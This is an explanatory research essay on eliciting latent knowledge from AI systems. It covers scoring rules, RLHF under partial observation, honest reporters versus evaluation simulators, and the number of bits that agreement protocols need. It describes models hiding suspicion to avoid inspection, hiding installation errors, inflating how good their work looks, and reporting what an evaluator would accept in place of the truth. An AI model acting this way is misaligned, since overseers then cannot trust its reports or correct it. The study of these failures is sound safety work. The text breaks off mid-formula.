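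The overseer also has to be careful about letting the report determine whether an inspection happens, because the model can then do better by hiding its suspicion. Suppose the guard opens the vault only if the model reports a probability of at least 0.2 that the camera has been fooled, and the overseer otherwise applies squared loss to the camera picture. If A reports honestly, the guard inspects and A's expected loss is 0.54. If A reports B's belief, the vault stays closed and A's expected loss is 0.18.

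*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a similar problem with markets that forecast the results of several possible actions. If the organisers always take the action with the best forecast, they never test the forecasts for the others, and traders may not have an incentive to be truthful. One remedy is to choose the action at random, giving each one some chance. For the vault, the overseer could inspect with some probability after every report, score the report only when an inspection happens, and divide the loss by that probability. A report that makes inspection less likely then incurs a proportionally larger loss if an inspection happens. The model also must not know in advance which nights the guard will skip, since *q* is effectively zero on those nights.

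### What a source of data can elicit

Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues (2023), in *Elicitability*, study the general version of this problem. An analyst reports on something that the person paying for the report can't observe directly, and the payment can depend only on the report and some trusted data. Their main example is a drug company that has estimated what fraction of patients a new drug helps. A regulator can run a few trials of its own, but not enough to estimate that fraction.

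They describe the information in a report as a way of sorting beliefs into groups. A payment rule elicits that information if the analyst always expects a lower payment for reporting a belief in the wrong group. In their first theorem, they prove that if reports can be any length, such a rule exists exactly when any two beliefs in different groups imply different probabilities for the trusted data.

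With a trial on one patient, the regulator can elicit the company's average estimate of the fraction of patients the drug helps, but nothing else. The company might be sure that the drug helps half of all patients, or might think it equally likely to help everyone or nobody. Either way, the company would put the chance of success in one trial at one half. Two trials let the regulator distinguish these beliefs, because the company expects the results to agree half the time under the first belief and every time under the second. The regulator can then also elicit the variance of the company's belief, but cannot elicit the median or the most likely fraction with any finite number of trials.

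More generally, Azrieli and colleagues prove that *N* − 1 independent observations are always enough to elicit the full belief when there are *N* possible states and each produces a different distribution of data. Suppose the fake diamond in the vault looks right in only 80 per cent of pictures, independently each time. One picture isn't enough, because it is as likely to look right with a fake as with an 80 per cent chance of a safe diamond and a 20 per cent chance of an empty pedestal. But two pictures disagree only if there is a fake, and then with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The overseer can elicit the probability of disagreement, which is 0.096 for model A, and divide by 0.32 to get the 0.3 probability of a fooled camera. If the fake always looks right, the overseer can't distinguish it from a safe diamond with any number of pictures.

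A single observation is sometimes enough to elicit a belief about infinitely many possibilities. In the German tank problem, an army has numbered its tanks from 1 upwards, and an observer sees the number on one tank chosen at random. Let *w* be 1 if the number is 1 or 2, −2 if it is 3, and 0 otherwise. If there are only one or two tanks, *w* is always 1. If there are three or more, its average is zero, because tanks 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely to be seen and their values sum to zero. An analyst's expected value of *w* is therefore their probability that there are at most two tanks. Similar formulas give the probability of at most three, at most four and so on, so one observed number can elicit the analyst's whole belief, even though it would be a poor basis for estimating how many tanks there are.

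This difference between eliciting and estimating also changes which data sources count as better. David Blackwell's standard comparison ranks one source above another if adding noise to the first could reproduce the second. Suppose a laboratory reports the true result of a drug trial 90 per cent of the time and flips a coin otherwise. Blackwell's ordering ranks accurate reports above these noisy ones. But if the true chance of success is θ, the laboratory reports success with probability 0.05 + 0.9θ, from which the regulator can calculate θ. The two sources therefore elicit the same information. A source that reports the true result half the time and the opposite result half the time elicits nothing.

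Blackwell's ordering requires a table of probabilities that converts one source into the other, while the elicitation ordering of Azrieli and colleagues allows any table of numbers, including negative ones. A source that is better in Blackwell's sense is therefore at least as good for elicitation, but the reverse isn't true. For example, inspecting every night is better in Blackwell's sense than inspecting at random one night in a hundred, but both elicit the same beliefs.

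The disadvantage of noisy data is that it requires a wider range of payments. To match a payment of 1 for success and 0 for failure in the clean trial, the regulator would have to pay about 1.056 for a reported success in the noisy trial and charge about 0.056 for a reported failure. If payments can't be negative, no rule for the noisy trial gives the same incentives, and the ordering moves closer to Blackwell's and sometimes coincides with it.

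Extra data doesn't necessarily make lying more expensive, either. Suppose the regulator pays 2*my* − *m*², where *m* is the reported average and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A company whose true average is 0.7 expects 0.49 if it reports honestly and 0.45 if it reports 0.9. Azrieli and colleagues show that if honest reports keep the same expected payments and payments change continuously with the reported belief, even ten trials can't raise the cost of that lie above 0.04.

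### What evaluators' feedback can't reveal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgments of its behaviour, and those people may see only part of what the model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what such judgments reveal about the evaluator's values. The unknown is the "return", the total value to the evaluator of everything that happened, whereas the vault's overseer wants to know the model's belief. In both problems, the feedback depends on the unknown only through a matrix, so it can't reveal any difference that the matrix maps to zero.

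The evaluator compares pairs of observations, forms a belief about what happened in each case, and tends to prefer the one with the higher expected return. Even with unlimited comparisons and full knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs, two kinds of difference stay hidden:

- **A constant added to every return.** This is harmless, because it doesn't affect which behaviour is best.
- **A change that averages to zero under every belief the evaluator forms.** Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity, counting only those that could come from changing the rewards for individual states. These can change which behaviour is best.

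In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. If the installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant was hiding errors. Suppose an evaluator who sees this log thinks the two cases are equally likely, and values a success without error-hiding at 5 and a success with it at 3. The feedback reveals only the average, 4. Values of 0 without error-hiding and 8 with it would give the same average, and training on those would teach the assistant to hide errors.

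Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator sees everything, so the model learns to do whatever looks best. Lang and colleagues prove that, if each state always produces the same observation and the behaviour that looks best isn't the best, the trained model shows at least one of two faults. One is deceptive inflation, in which the evaluator overestimates the model's performance more than they would under the best behaviour, which makes the model's behaviour look better. The other is overjustification, in which the model sacrifices real value so that the evaluator underestimates it less than they would under the best behaviour. To prove that an installation worked, for example, an assistant might print a long log that the user doesn't want.

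Modelling the evaluator's beliefs can help. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated evaluator on four versions of two installation tasks. Standard RLHF found the best behaviour in none of them, while RLHF that modelled the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors because the feedback left the returns ambiguous. Their theory predicted ambiguity in one of the three successes too, and they attribute that success to luck. They also prove that small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes about the returns if the feedback leaves no ambiguity. When the returns are ambiguous, a return function that fits the feedback can lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF.

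Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suppose that an evaluator thinks about a few features of an AI system's behavior and adds up their values, since people rarely form a probability distribution over everything the system might have done. In one example, the features of a piece of code are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The evaluator rates four pieces of code and believes that none has a vulnerability, although one valid piece does. The ratings therefore contain no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, and a return function that rewards vulnerabilities would fit the feedback perfectly.

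One more example fixes this. Suppose the evaluator gave 4 to a valid piece of code whose vulnerability they missed, and then gives −6 to another valid piece whose vulnerability they notice. If the training system is given what the evaluator believed in each case, it can infer that validity is worth 4 and a vulnerability −10. It can then correct the mistaken rating from 4 to −6, even though the evaluator never discovers the mistake. In general, the system can make such corrections if the true features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believed were present in the examples.

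It is hard to know what the evaluator believed. Lang and Forré show that a broader model of these beliefs can replace the exact one if it can represent every combination of returns and feedback that the exact one can, and if it leaves no ambiguity. However, a broader model can leave more ambiguity than the exact one. As a preliminary proposal, they suggest building the broader model from the internal representations of a large AI model. Lang and colleagues point out that evaluators could instead ask the AI system about whatever they can't see, but this would require a way to elicit its latent knowledge.

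### Several outcomes for one report

An overseer can sometimes get more from feedback by comparing a single report with several outcomes. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues, 2017) studies losses that make this comparison, such as the one described earlier that elicits the variance from two independent draws.

Their most striking example is the two-norm of a distribution, which is the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. It is 1 when the model is certain and lower when the probability is more spread out. For model A it is √(0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), or about 0.68. Like the related measure of uncertainty described earlier (1 minus the sum of the squares), it takes as many numbers as the whole distribution with one outcome, but only one number with two independent outcomes. A suitable loss is

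(*r* − *m*)²,

where *m* is 1 if the two outcomes are the same and 0 if they differ. The best report is the chance of a match, which is the sum of the squared probabilities, and the link takes its square root. For a belief about twenty yes-or-no facts, the report shrinks from 1,048,575 numbers to one.

This works because a second outcome changes the shape of the sets of beliefs that can share a report. With one outcome and an identifiable report of one number, the beliefs that share a report satisfy a linear equation in the probabilities. With two outcomes, the equation can be quadratic. If each outcome has three possible values, the beliefs with a given two-norm lie on a circle, which one quadratic equation can describe. Similarly, with *k* independent outcomes, one reported number is enough to elicit the *k*-norm, which uses *k*th powers. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues prove that *k* −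 1 outcomes aren't enough if the report and link are smooth and each outcome has at least three possible values.

For other properties, the number of reported numbers needed falls more gradually as more outcomes are observed. The fourth central moment needs four numbers with one observed outcome, but three are enough with two outcomes, and one is enough with four. Extra outcomes don't always help, though. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues construct a property of distributions over three possible outcomes that can't be elicited with one smooth number from any finite number of observed outcomes, although two numbers and one observed outcome are enough.

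These losses could simplify some learning problems. For example, an ecologist might want to know how species diversity varies with rainfall. If diversity is measured by the two-norm, ordinary losses require a model to predict the probability of every species at each level of rainfall. A loss that compares two specimens can train a model to predict diversity directly.

But *Multi-Observation Regression* (2018) explains that this kind of training needs several independent outcomes for the same input, and most datasets have only one. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues suggest grouping nearly identical inputs. They tested this on simulated data with a constant variance and a mean that rose and fell in waves. With enough data, fitting a straight line to the variance using neighbouring pairs was much more accurate than fitting straight lines to the first two moments and combining them.

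The loss for the two-norm needs two separate draws of the state, but the diamond has only one state on a particular night. Opening the vault twice reveals that same state both times, so *m* is always 1 and the best report is 1, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible states. The two pictures of the flickering fake don't meet this requirement either, because they were independent only given the state.

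An overseer could try using two similar nights, but this would work only if the model held the same belief about each and treated them as independent. Suppose the model thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a thief has a copy of the key. If the thief has one, the diamond will be gone on both nights, and if not, it will be safe on both. If the nights were independent, each with a 0.7 chance that the diamond is safe, their outcomes would match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. But this model is certain that they will match, so its best report is 1, the same as if it were certain that the diamond was safe.

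## Honest answers and answers the evaluator would accept

Suppose the overseer solves the problem of partial feedback, at least during training, so that the model reports every number the overseer wants and the overseer knows the right answer to every question. The model may still learn to give whatever answer the overseer would judge correct, which is always the right answer in training but may not be later.

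### Two reporters with the same loss

Christiano and colleagues show how this could happen in their Bayes-net test case. The people who label the training data do inference much like the SmartVault's predictor, but with a different Bayes net. They look at the video and the planned actions, infer what probably happened, and answer questions based on that inference.

The reporter can produce its answers in two ways:

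- **The honest reporter**, ARC's "direct translator", reads the predictor's variables and converts them into the human's, for example by turning the diamond's coordinates into "Inside the SmartVault".
- **The evaluation simulator**, ARC's "human simulator", takes only the video and the actions from the predictor. It then works out what a person would conclude from them.

The developers might collect training examples by letting a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious. People then always reach the right conclusion, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. They differ only when a stronger AI fakes the camera footage in a way no person would notice. The honest reporter then answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe, even though the predictor has represented the theft. If the training labels contain human mistakes,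 the simulator can have the lower loss because it reproduces them.

Asking for more numbers doesn't distinguish an honest reporter from one that simulates the evaluator. In the earlier three-state example, model A assigned probabilities of 0.6 to a safe diamond, 0.3 to a fooled camera and 0.1 to a theft in plain view. An evaluator who trusts the camera might assign 0.9, 0 and 0.1. The honest reporter would state A's three numbers, while the simulator would state the evaluator's.

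### The problem as a causal diagram

Friedl and colleagues prove theorems about this worry using causal influence diagrams. These are Bayes nets that also include decision variables, which an agent sets, and utility variables, which represent the training reward. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent has that variable's value when it decides.

One of their examples is a model that reviews code. One variable is whether the code is correct, another is the model's answer, and a third is the verdict of a human engineer. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the verdict and 0 otherwise. The theorems use four ideas:

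- **Observable and latent variables.** A variable is observable to an agent if an arrow runs directly from it to the agent's decision. All other variables are latent for that agent. The developers can base the reward only on variables they observe.
- **The model's beliefs.** The model has its own diagram of the world. It contains the same variables as the true one, but its arrows and probabilities may be wrong. The model is never mistaken about what it observes.
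- **Honesty.** An answer is honest if no other answer is more probable under the model's own diagram, given what it observes.
- **Robust capability.** A robustly capable agent earns the highest possible expected reward under every distribution of situations in a given set.

Suppose a weather model's wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", while the developers check the model's answers against another station. A robustly capable model would stop relying on the gauge and estimate the wind from its other readings.

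Honest answers can be false. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are 99 per cent accurate will sometimes honestly make the wrong call, and so will one who wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, honesty and truthfulness coincide when the model is capable enough and its observations determine the answer. Rewarding true answers would then reward honesty, but the developers would have to recognise which answers are true.

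### When the evaluator makes mistakes in training

The first theorem states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if, given what the model observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. The reward depends on matching the evaluator's verdict, so the agent's best policy is to give the most likely verdict.

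Suppose the engineer always passes correct code but misses 80 per cent of timing bugs. The model is 90 per cent sure that a program has a timing bug and sees no other problem. The engineer will pass the program with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. Answering "correct" therefore earns 0.82 on average, while the honest answer, "incorrect", earns 0.18.

Random mistakes need not have this effect. If the engineer mislabelled a random fifth of all programs, the chance of an "incorrect" verdict would be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the honest answer would still be best.

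The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the best policy depends on the state of the world and the answer affects only the reward, so it doesn't directly cover a system whose answers change what the evaluator later observes. "Dishonest" means only that the agent gives some dishonest answers. It may still answer honestly wherever the engineer is reliable.

### When training feedback is perfect

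The second theorem doesn't need any mistakes in training. It has three conditions:

1. The training reward follows the evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator never makes mistakes on the training distributions, but does on some other distribution.
3. The training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions.

The theorem states that training may then produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

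To prove it, Friedl and colleagues compare two goals, stating the truth and matching the evaluator. When the evaluator is always right, the same policies are best for both goals. An agent that tries to match the evaluator everywhere is therefore fully capable in training, and an indifferent training strategy may produce it. In the code example, even if every training label is correct, the model could have learned to predict either whether the code is correct or whether the engineer thinks it is. The two predictions differ only when the code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

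The theorem shows only that training may produce a dishonest agent. It gives no probability, and it also allows training to produce an honest one. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either, so an indifferent strategy might still have a strong tendency towards honest reporters that nobody has yet demonstrated. The theorem means that developers can't be certain a model is honest just because it gave correct answers in training.

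### Why a scoring rule doesn't settle it

A scoring rule assumes that the forecaster already wants a good score, whereas ELK training has to shape the model's goals. In an appendix, Friedl and colleagues compare this with a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding what the object is worth to you is the best strategy, but only because the auctioneer will hand it over if you win. A solution to ELK would let people ask the model a question and expect an honest answer, with no reward attached.

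Proper scoring rules take a whole probability distribution as the report. For plain assertions, a reward of 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one encourages honesty. For example, if an infallible video review checks every call a referee makes, the referee does best by making the call that seems most probable, even though some calls will be wrong.

The appendix cites the proof that no scoring rule elicits the most likely value, but that result concerns quantities that can be any real number. For a finite list of answers, such as "correct" and "incorrect", this reward is 0-1 loss with the sign reversed, which does elicit the most likely answer, so a suitable score exists for the code reviewer. However, the developers don't have the true answers for hard code or any assurance about what the model will do when nobody is scoring it.

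Asking for a probability wouldn't change this. Suppose the developers use squared loss to score the model's stated probability that the code is correct against the engineer's verdict. If the verdict always matches the truth in training, the probability of a "correct" verdict equals the probability that the code is correct, so the honest reporter and the simulator would give the same number every time. This is an inference from the theorem's argument, since the paper covers only single best guesses.

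### Whether the model has the overseer's concepts

The theorems assume that the model and its developers share a list of variables. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, study when one agent can be sure that another has an equivalent of its concepts. They imagine two agents who make the same predictions about a pair of observations but explain the observations with different hidden variables. Each agent's hidden variable must account for the whole connection between the two observations, so that once you know its value, one observation gives no further information about the other.

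Under these assumptions, the first agent can guarantee that its variable is a function of the second agent's exactly when each observation alone determines the first agent's variable. This condition is necessary because the second agent could use one of the observations as its hidden variable. This is allowed because the two observations are independent once the chosen one is known. The first agent's variable must then be a function of that observation, and the same argument applies to the other one.

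The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. Two distant regions of the gas have the same temperature, so it can be measured in either one, and given that temperature, their detailed states are independent. Many pairs of observations have no such variable, although Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version of their result for approximate cases.

The presence of the diamond would pass this test if a camera and a scale under the pedestal each always revealed it and had nothing else in common. If a fake can fool the camera, which is the case that worries the overseer most, the picture no longer determines whether the diamond is there. The predictor might still have an equivalent variable, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Even when a translation exists, training might not find it.

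### Labels from someone who knows more

One response is to make the evaluator harder to simulate. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera software. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only 12, 17 and 90 and concludes nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer would then contradict the operator's label.

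*Split Personality Training* (2026) uses a similar method to train an honest persona in a language model. The model that writes the training data has a biased and an unbiased set of instructions, and information about which set produced each response. A reviewer who reads only the response lacks this information, so simulating that reviewer isn't enough to reproduce the data.

But the reporter could simulate someone better informed. In the vault, it could simulate a person who checks all hundred weaknesses. Its answers would fit the operator's labels but miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. Christiano and colleagues also consider letting AI assistants teach people more about the world. They object that gradient descent may find some knowledge with much less computation than human science, even with AI help. Better labels therefore make the evaluator right in more situations,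 but the second theorem still applies if any remain where the evaluator is wrong.

### Penalising the simulator

Developers can also stop being indifferent. A regulariser adds a penalty to the training loss for some feature of the reporter other than its answers, such as its complexity. Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would favour the honest reporter, and tried to imagine a case in which each one would fail:

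| What the penalty discourages | Why it might favour honesty | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The honest reporter needs a translation, while the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | With a large enough predictor, the translation could be more complex |
| Computation | The honest reporter can reuse the predictor's work | Simulating people may be cheap on the training questions |
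| Using late steps of the predictor's computation | The honest reporter doesn't need the finished video | The predictor may work out what people will believe before it works out the truth |
| Working with many different predictors | The simulator needs only the video, so it can work with almost any predictor | The simulator can check for the expected predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
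| Inconsistency between situations | The simulator considers each situation separately | The simulator can learn to pass the consistency checks |

The failure in the third row could happen if a robber first tampers with the camera and later steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the predictor has computed that the tampering succeeds, it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but still uncertain whether the robber will take it. A reporter under pressure to answer early could therefore answer "safe" at that point.

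The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe further ideas from a contest in early 2022, which drew 197 proposals. One idea was to penalise sudden changes in the reporter's answers. Suppose a robber raises a screen showing an intact room, a little faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The simulator's answer then switches from "stolen" to "safe" although the world has barely changed, while the honest reporter's answer stays the same.

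This penalty could also fail if a predictor stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" would change its internal state only slightly but change the meaning a lot, so the honest reporter would be the one whose answers changed suddenly.

These counterexamples describe possible predictors but don't show that ordinary training would produce one. Christiano and colleagues reject any method that could plausibly fail because they want one that works however capable the model becomes. They thought that penalizing computation might still work with a clever dataset. In 2021, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution exists.

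### Treating verdicts as evidence

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes to stop rewarding approved answers. Developers would rewrite most training text as records of what people said, such as "The guard said that the diamond is safe", with the source and date. They would reserve plain statements, such as "The diamond is safe", for direct measurements, proofs, the results of computations, and hypotheses whose truth the model has to infer. Whenever the data contain a claim, the model must consider its truth as one possible explanation for why someone made it.

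The training target is the set of probabilities that follow from a prior and a fixed body of data. An overseer can then ask how likely it is that the diamond is safe, and separately how likely a guard would be to say so. The guard's verdict is evidence that the diamond is safe, but the guard might also say so because the camera was fooled.

This removes the reward for matching the evaluator, but the model still has to learn what the plain statement means, and in most subjects it will rarely see the truth directly. Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough data, facts about the world will explain people's claims better than other statements do, and that the model will learn the intended meaning of plain statements. If "The diamond is safe" came to mean "A careful observer would say that the diamond is safe", they expect that meaning to explain the rest of the data less efficiently.

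They propose testing these assumptions, for example by comparing the model's answers across paraphrases, translations and contradictory statements. They acknowledge that the design doesn't fully solve ELK, because a network might have beliefs that it can't express in words. Friedl and colleagues say that their own results also apply to non-agentic systems of this kind.

### Asking for a better evaluator

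Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, accept that the feedback is flawed and tell the model how by describing, in each training prompt, the evaluator who will judge the answer. After training, the developers describe a better evaluator than any the model has encountered and hope the model will answer as that evaluator would want.

In one experiment, Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political writing labelled by viewpoint, two progressive and two conservative. They then tested it with a new label, "UNBIASED". An AI grader rated 64.8 per cent of its paired responses even-handed, compared with 49.8 per cent after training without labels and 49.4 per cent after training with shuffled labels. The original model scored 82.0 per cent with the same unbiased instruction, though it refused more often. The labels recovered a little under half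 of the even-handedness lost through biased training. Because related Claude models wrote the training responses and graded the results, the researchers treat the numbers as a guide to the direction of the effect.

In another experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to say whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. When the user was wrong, the model got a reward of 1 for saying so and *s* for agreeing, where *s* measured how suggestible the evaluator was. In training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the label gave it as a percentage of 1.5. In testing, the label was set to 0 per cent.

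| Training | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The result varied a lot between runs. In six of the nine runs with correct labels, the model learned to follow the labels, while in the other three it kept the original model's tendency to agree with the user.

The reward formula also makes this test easier than it may appear. About half the time, *s* was below 1, and the model received more reward for rejecting a wrong sum than for accepting it. A model that followed the labels had therefore already given correct answers in training, and the 0 per cent label extended that pattern. The developers could also check every sum. The experiment shows that labels can steer a model away from a known flaw in its feedback, but it doesn't test whether the model will reveal something no evaluator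 could have checked.

The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar proposal in its contest and described how it might fail. The model could learn how each real evaluator behaves, then respond badly to a description that fits no evaluator it could have faced, perhaps by treating the description as an accident. Harris and colleagues expect a model to take the description at least partly at face value, but they are unsure and think the problem deserves more attention.

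### What a longer report can fix

A longer report can help when a short answer leaves out information that the feedback reveals. In the timing-bug example, the model's best one-word answer was "correct", although the model was 90 per cent sure there was a bug. If the overseer instead asks for the probability that the engineer will pass the code, and scores the answer with squared loss, the model's best report is 0.82. An overseer who knows that the engineer catches 20 per cent of these bugs can calculate the model's probability of a bug as (1 − 0.82)/0.2 = 0.9.

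This depends on knowing the engineer's error rate for the code in question. If the engineer misses every bug of some other kind, the best report is 1 whether the model thinks the code is sound or is certain it has such a bug. This is the rank limit from the previous section, and reporting more numbers can't overcome it.

Longer reports allow more consistency checks, which may make simulation harder. But a simulator trained on perfect labels could still fill in all 1,048,575 numbers for twenty facts with the evaluator's probabilities, and these would form a coherent joint distribution. To distinguish it from an honest reporter, the overseer would need a case where the evaluator is wrong and someone else knows the truth, or evidence from the model's internal activity about how it produces its answers.

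## Bits two parties must exchange to agree

The counts so far don't account for how precise each reported number has to be. Counting bits includes that precision, so packing a whole belief into one number doesn't reduce the total.

### Precision and preference labels

Suppose an overseer wants to know a probability to within 0.01. Fifty intervals of width 0.02 cover the range from 0 to 1, and the model can identify one of them with 6 bits, since 2⁶ is 64. The overseer then uses the midpoint of that interval as the estimate. In general, limiting the error to ε takes log₂(1/(2ε)) bits, rounded up. Making the answer ten times as precise adds about 3.3 bits.

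A full belief about twenty yes-or-no facts has 1,048,575 free probabilities, and its cost in bits depends on which errors matter:

- **Each joint outcome right to within 0.01.** The model can leave out every outcome with a probability of 0.01 or less. At most 99 outcomes remain, and each takes 20 bits to name and 6 bits for its probability, so about 2,600 bits are enough. But a model that thinks all the outcomes equally likely would send an empty report.
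- **Every event right to within 0.01.** An event here is any set of joint outcomes, such as "at least one lock has failed". This takes at least 4.9 million bits. The beliefs that come this close to any given belief fill at most 1 part in 25¹·⁰⁴⁸·⁵⁷⁵ of the space of possible beliefs, so the model needs at least 25¹·⁰⁴⁸·⁵⁷⁵ different messages. That works out at about 4.6 bits for each free probability.

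When people train a model with RLHF, information flows the other way, from the evaluator to the model. The evaluator labels one of two responses as better, so each label carries at most one bit. There are only 2ᵏ possible sequences of *k* labels, so picking out one of 2ᵏ possibilities takes at least *k* labels, even if each comparison depends on the earlier answers. Twenty labels can pick out one of 1,048,576 possibilities only if every label splits the remaining possibilities in half.

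Most labels carry less than a full bit. If the model could already predict the evaluator's choice with 90 per cent confidence, the label carries 0.47 bits on average. If the evaluator picks the wrong response at random one time in ten, each label carries at most 0.53 bits about the true preference, and reliably identifying one of 1,048,576 possibilities takes at least about 38 labels. But labels only have to supply what the model doesn't already know. If a model has learned from text 1,024 candidate accounts of what people want, ten well-chosen labels could in principle select one.

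### How quickly two estimates converge

Suppose two honest, rational people start with the same prior and then learn different things. In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that if their current estimates of a quantity are common knowledge (both know them, both know that both know them, and so on), the estimates must be equal. Aaronson asked how long the two would have to talk to reach that point. He at first conjectured that it might take absurdly long, which would explain why honest people disagree.

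Suppose two parties are estimating a quantity between 0 and 1, and they take turns announcing their current expected value for it. They count as agreeing when the probability that their estimates differ by more than ε is at most δ. Aaronson proved that this takes at most 1/(δε²) messages, however much each party knows. For example, they need at most 1,000 messages to agree to within 0.1 with a failure probability of 0.1.

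One of the paper's examples shows how an announcement conveys information. The quantity is (2*x* + *y*)/3, where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model knows *x* and the overseer knows *y*. If both are 1, the model's first estimate is 0.83 and the overseer's is 0.67. When the model announces 0.83, the overseer can tell that *x* is 1, so the quantity must be 1. The overseer announces 1, and the model agrees.

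The proof tracks the average square of each party's estimate over all the states the prior allows. When one party updates on the other's announced estimate, the average square of its new estimate exceeds that of the announced one by the average squared gap between the two. In the example, the model would announce 0.83 or 0.17, with an average square of 0.361. The overseer's new estimate is then 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, with an average square of 0.389. The difference is 0.028, or (1/6)², and the two estimates always differ by 1/6 at that point. As long as the parties haven't agreed, the gap exceeds ε with probability at least δ, so each message raises the average square by more than δε². The average square can't exceed 1, so the number of messages is at most 1/(δε²).

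These messages are still real numbers, so Aaronson also gives a version in which each message takes two bits. Both parties calculate the estimate of an imaginary listener who has heard the whole conversation but has no private information. The speaker then says "high" if their own estimate is more than ε/4 above the listener's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise. The number of messages still grows as 1/(δε²), but the proof has a constant factor of 3,072, which Aaronson did not try to reduce.

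The parties in this theorem are very unlike real people. In another of Aaronson's examples, Bob thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice thinks there is a 90 per cent chance. Once Alice has told Bob her estimate, she should expect him to move, on average, to 90 per cent. The failure probability δ comes from the shared prior, so if that prior is badly wrong about the world, the parties may fail to agree far more often than they expected.

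### What agreement leaves out

Two parties can agree on a quantity without either learning what the other knows. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives a case in which the parties agree before saying anything. Suppose an alarm is on if exactly one of two switches is up, and each switch is up with probability 1/2. The model can see one switch and the overseer can see the other. Each thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the alarm is on, so they already agree. The model could settle the question for the overseer by reporting the position of its switch, which takes one bit, but announcing estimates will never reveal that position.

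The problem is that each piece of evidence is useless without the other. Seeing the second switch reduces the expected squared error by 1/4 for someone who has seen the first, and by nothing for someone who hasn't. Frongillo and colleagues prove that agreement does imply accuracy in the opposite case, where a piece of evidence is always less useful to someone who already has the other party's. Accuracy here means closeness to what the parties would believe if they pooled all their evidence. An overseer who wants to rely on agreement therefore needs some reason to think that the model's evidence overlaps with their own in this way. The SmartVault's overseer may not have such a reason, since the camera footage might mean something quite different to someone who knew what the model knows about tampering.

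Two parties can also agree to within a fixed error while their estimates differ greatly in proportion. If one gives a catastrophe a probability of 10⁻² and the other 10⁻¹⁰, they agree to within 0.01. Frongillo and colleagues extend both results to other measures of error, including one based on the logarithmic score, under which these two estimates are far apart.

Even accurate agreement on a quantity conveys only that quantity. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) extends Aaronson's approach to lists of quantities, with bounds that also don't depend on the prior's complexity. The parties still have to choose the quantities.

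### Several objectives and different priors

A person and an AI system are unlikely to start with the same prior. Aran Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* does not assume a common prior, and it allows any number of parties and topics. Its setup has *N* agents, some human and some AI, and *M* objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each of *D* possible states of the world. The goal is for every pair of agents to agree to within ε on the expected value of every objective, with a total failure probability of at most δ.

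The framework measures how far apart two priors are by adding up the differences between the probabilities they give to each state. For the two beliefs about the camera described earlier, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.9, 0, 0.1), this distance is 0.6. Nayebi writes it as ν and proves three lower bounds on the number of bits, each up to a constant factor:

- **Any method of communication:** *MN*² log(1/ε).
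- **Methods that end with the agents' beliefs no further apart than their priors were:** *MN*²(ν + log(1/ε)).
- **Methods with gradual updating:** *MN*²(*D*ν + log(1/ε)). Here each bit of a message can change the relative likelihood of two states by at most a fixed factor, and the agents must first establish a common prior in a particular way.

Only the last bound includes the number of states. The general bound omits it because its proof uses an example in which the agents do share a prior. Nayebi gives this proof in an earlier version of the paper, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025).

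There is also an upper bound. Nayebi describes a procedure that takes on the order of

*MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(ε²δ²)

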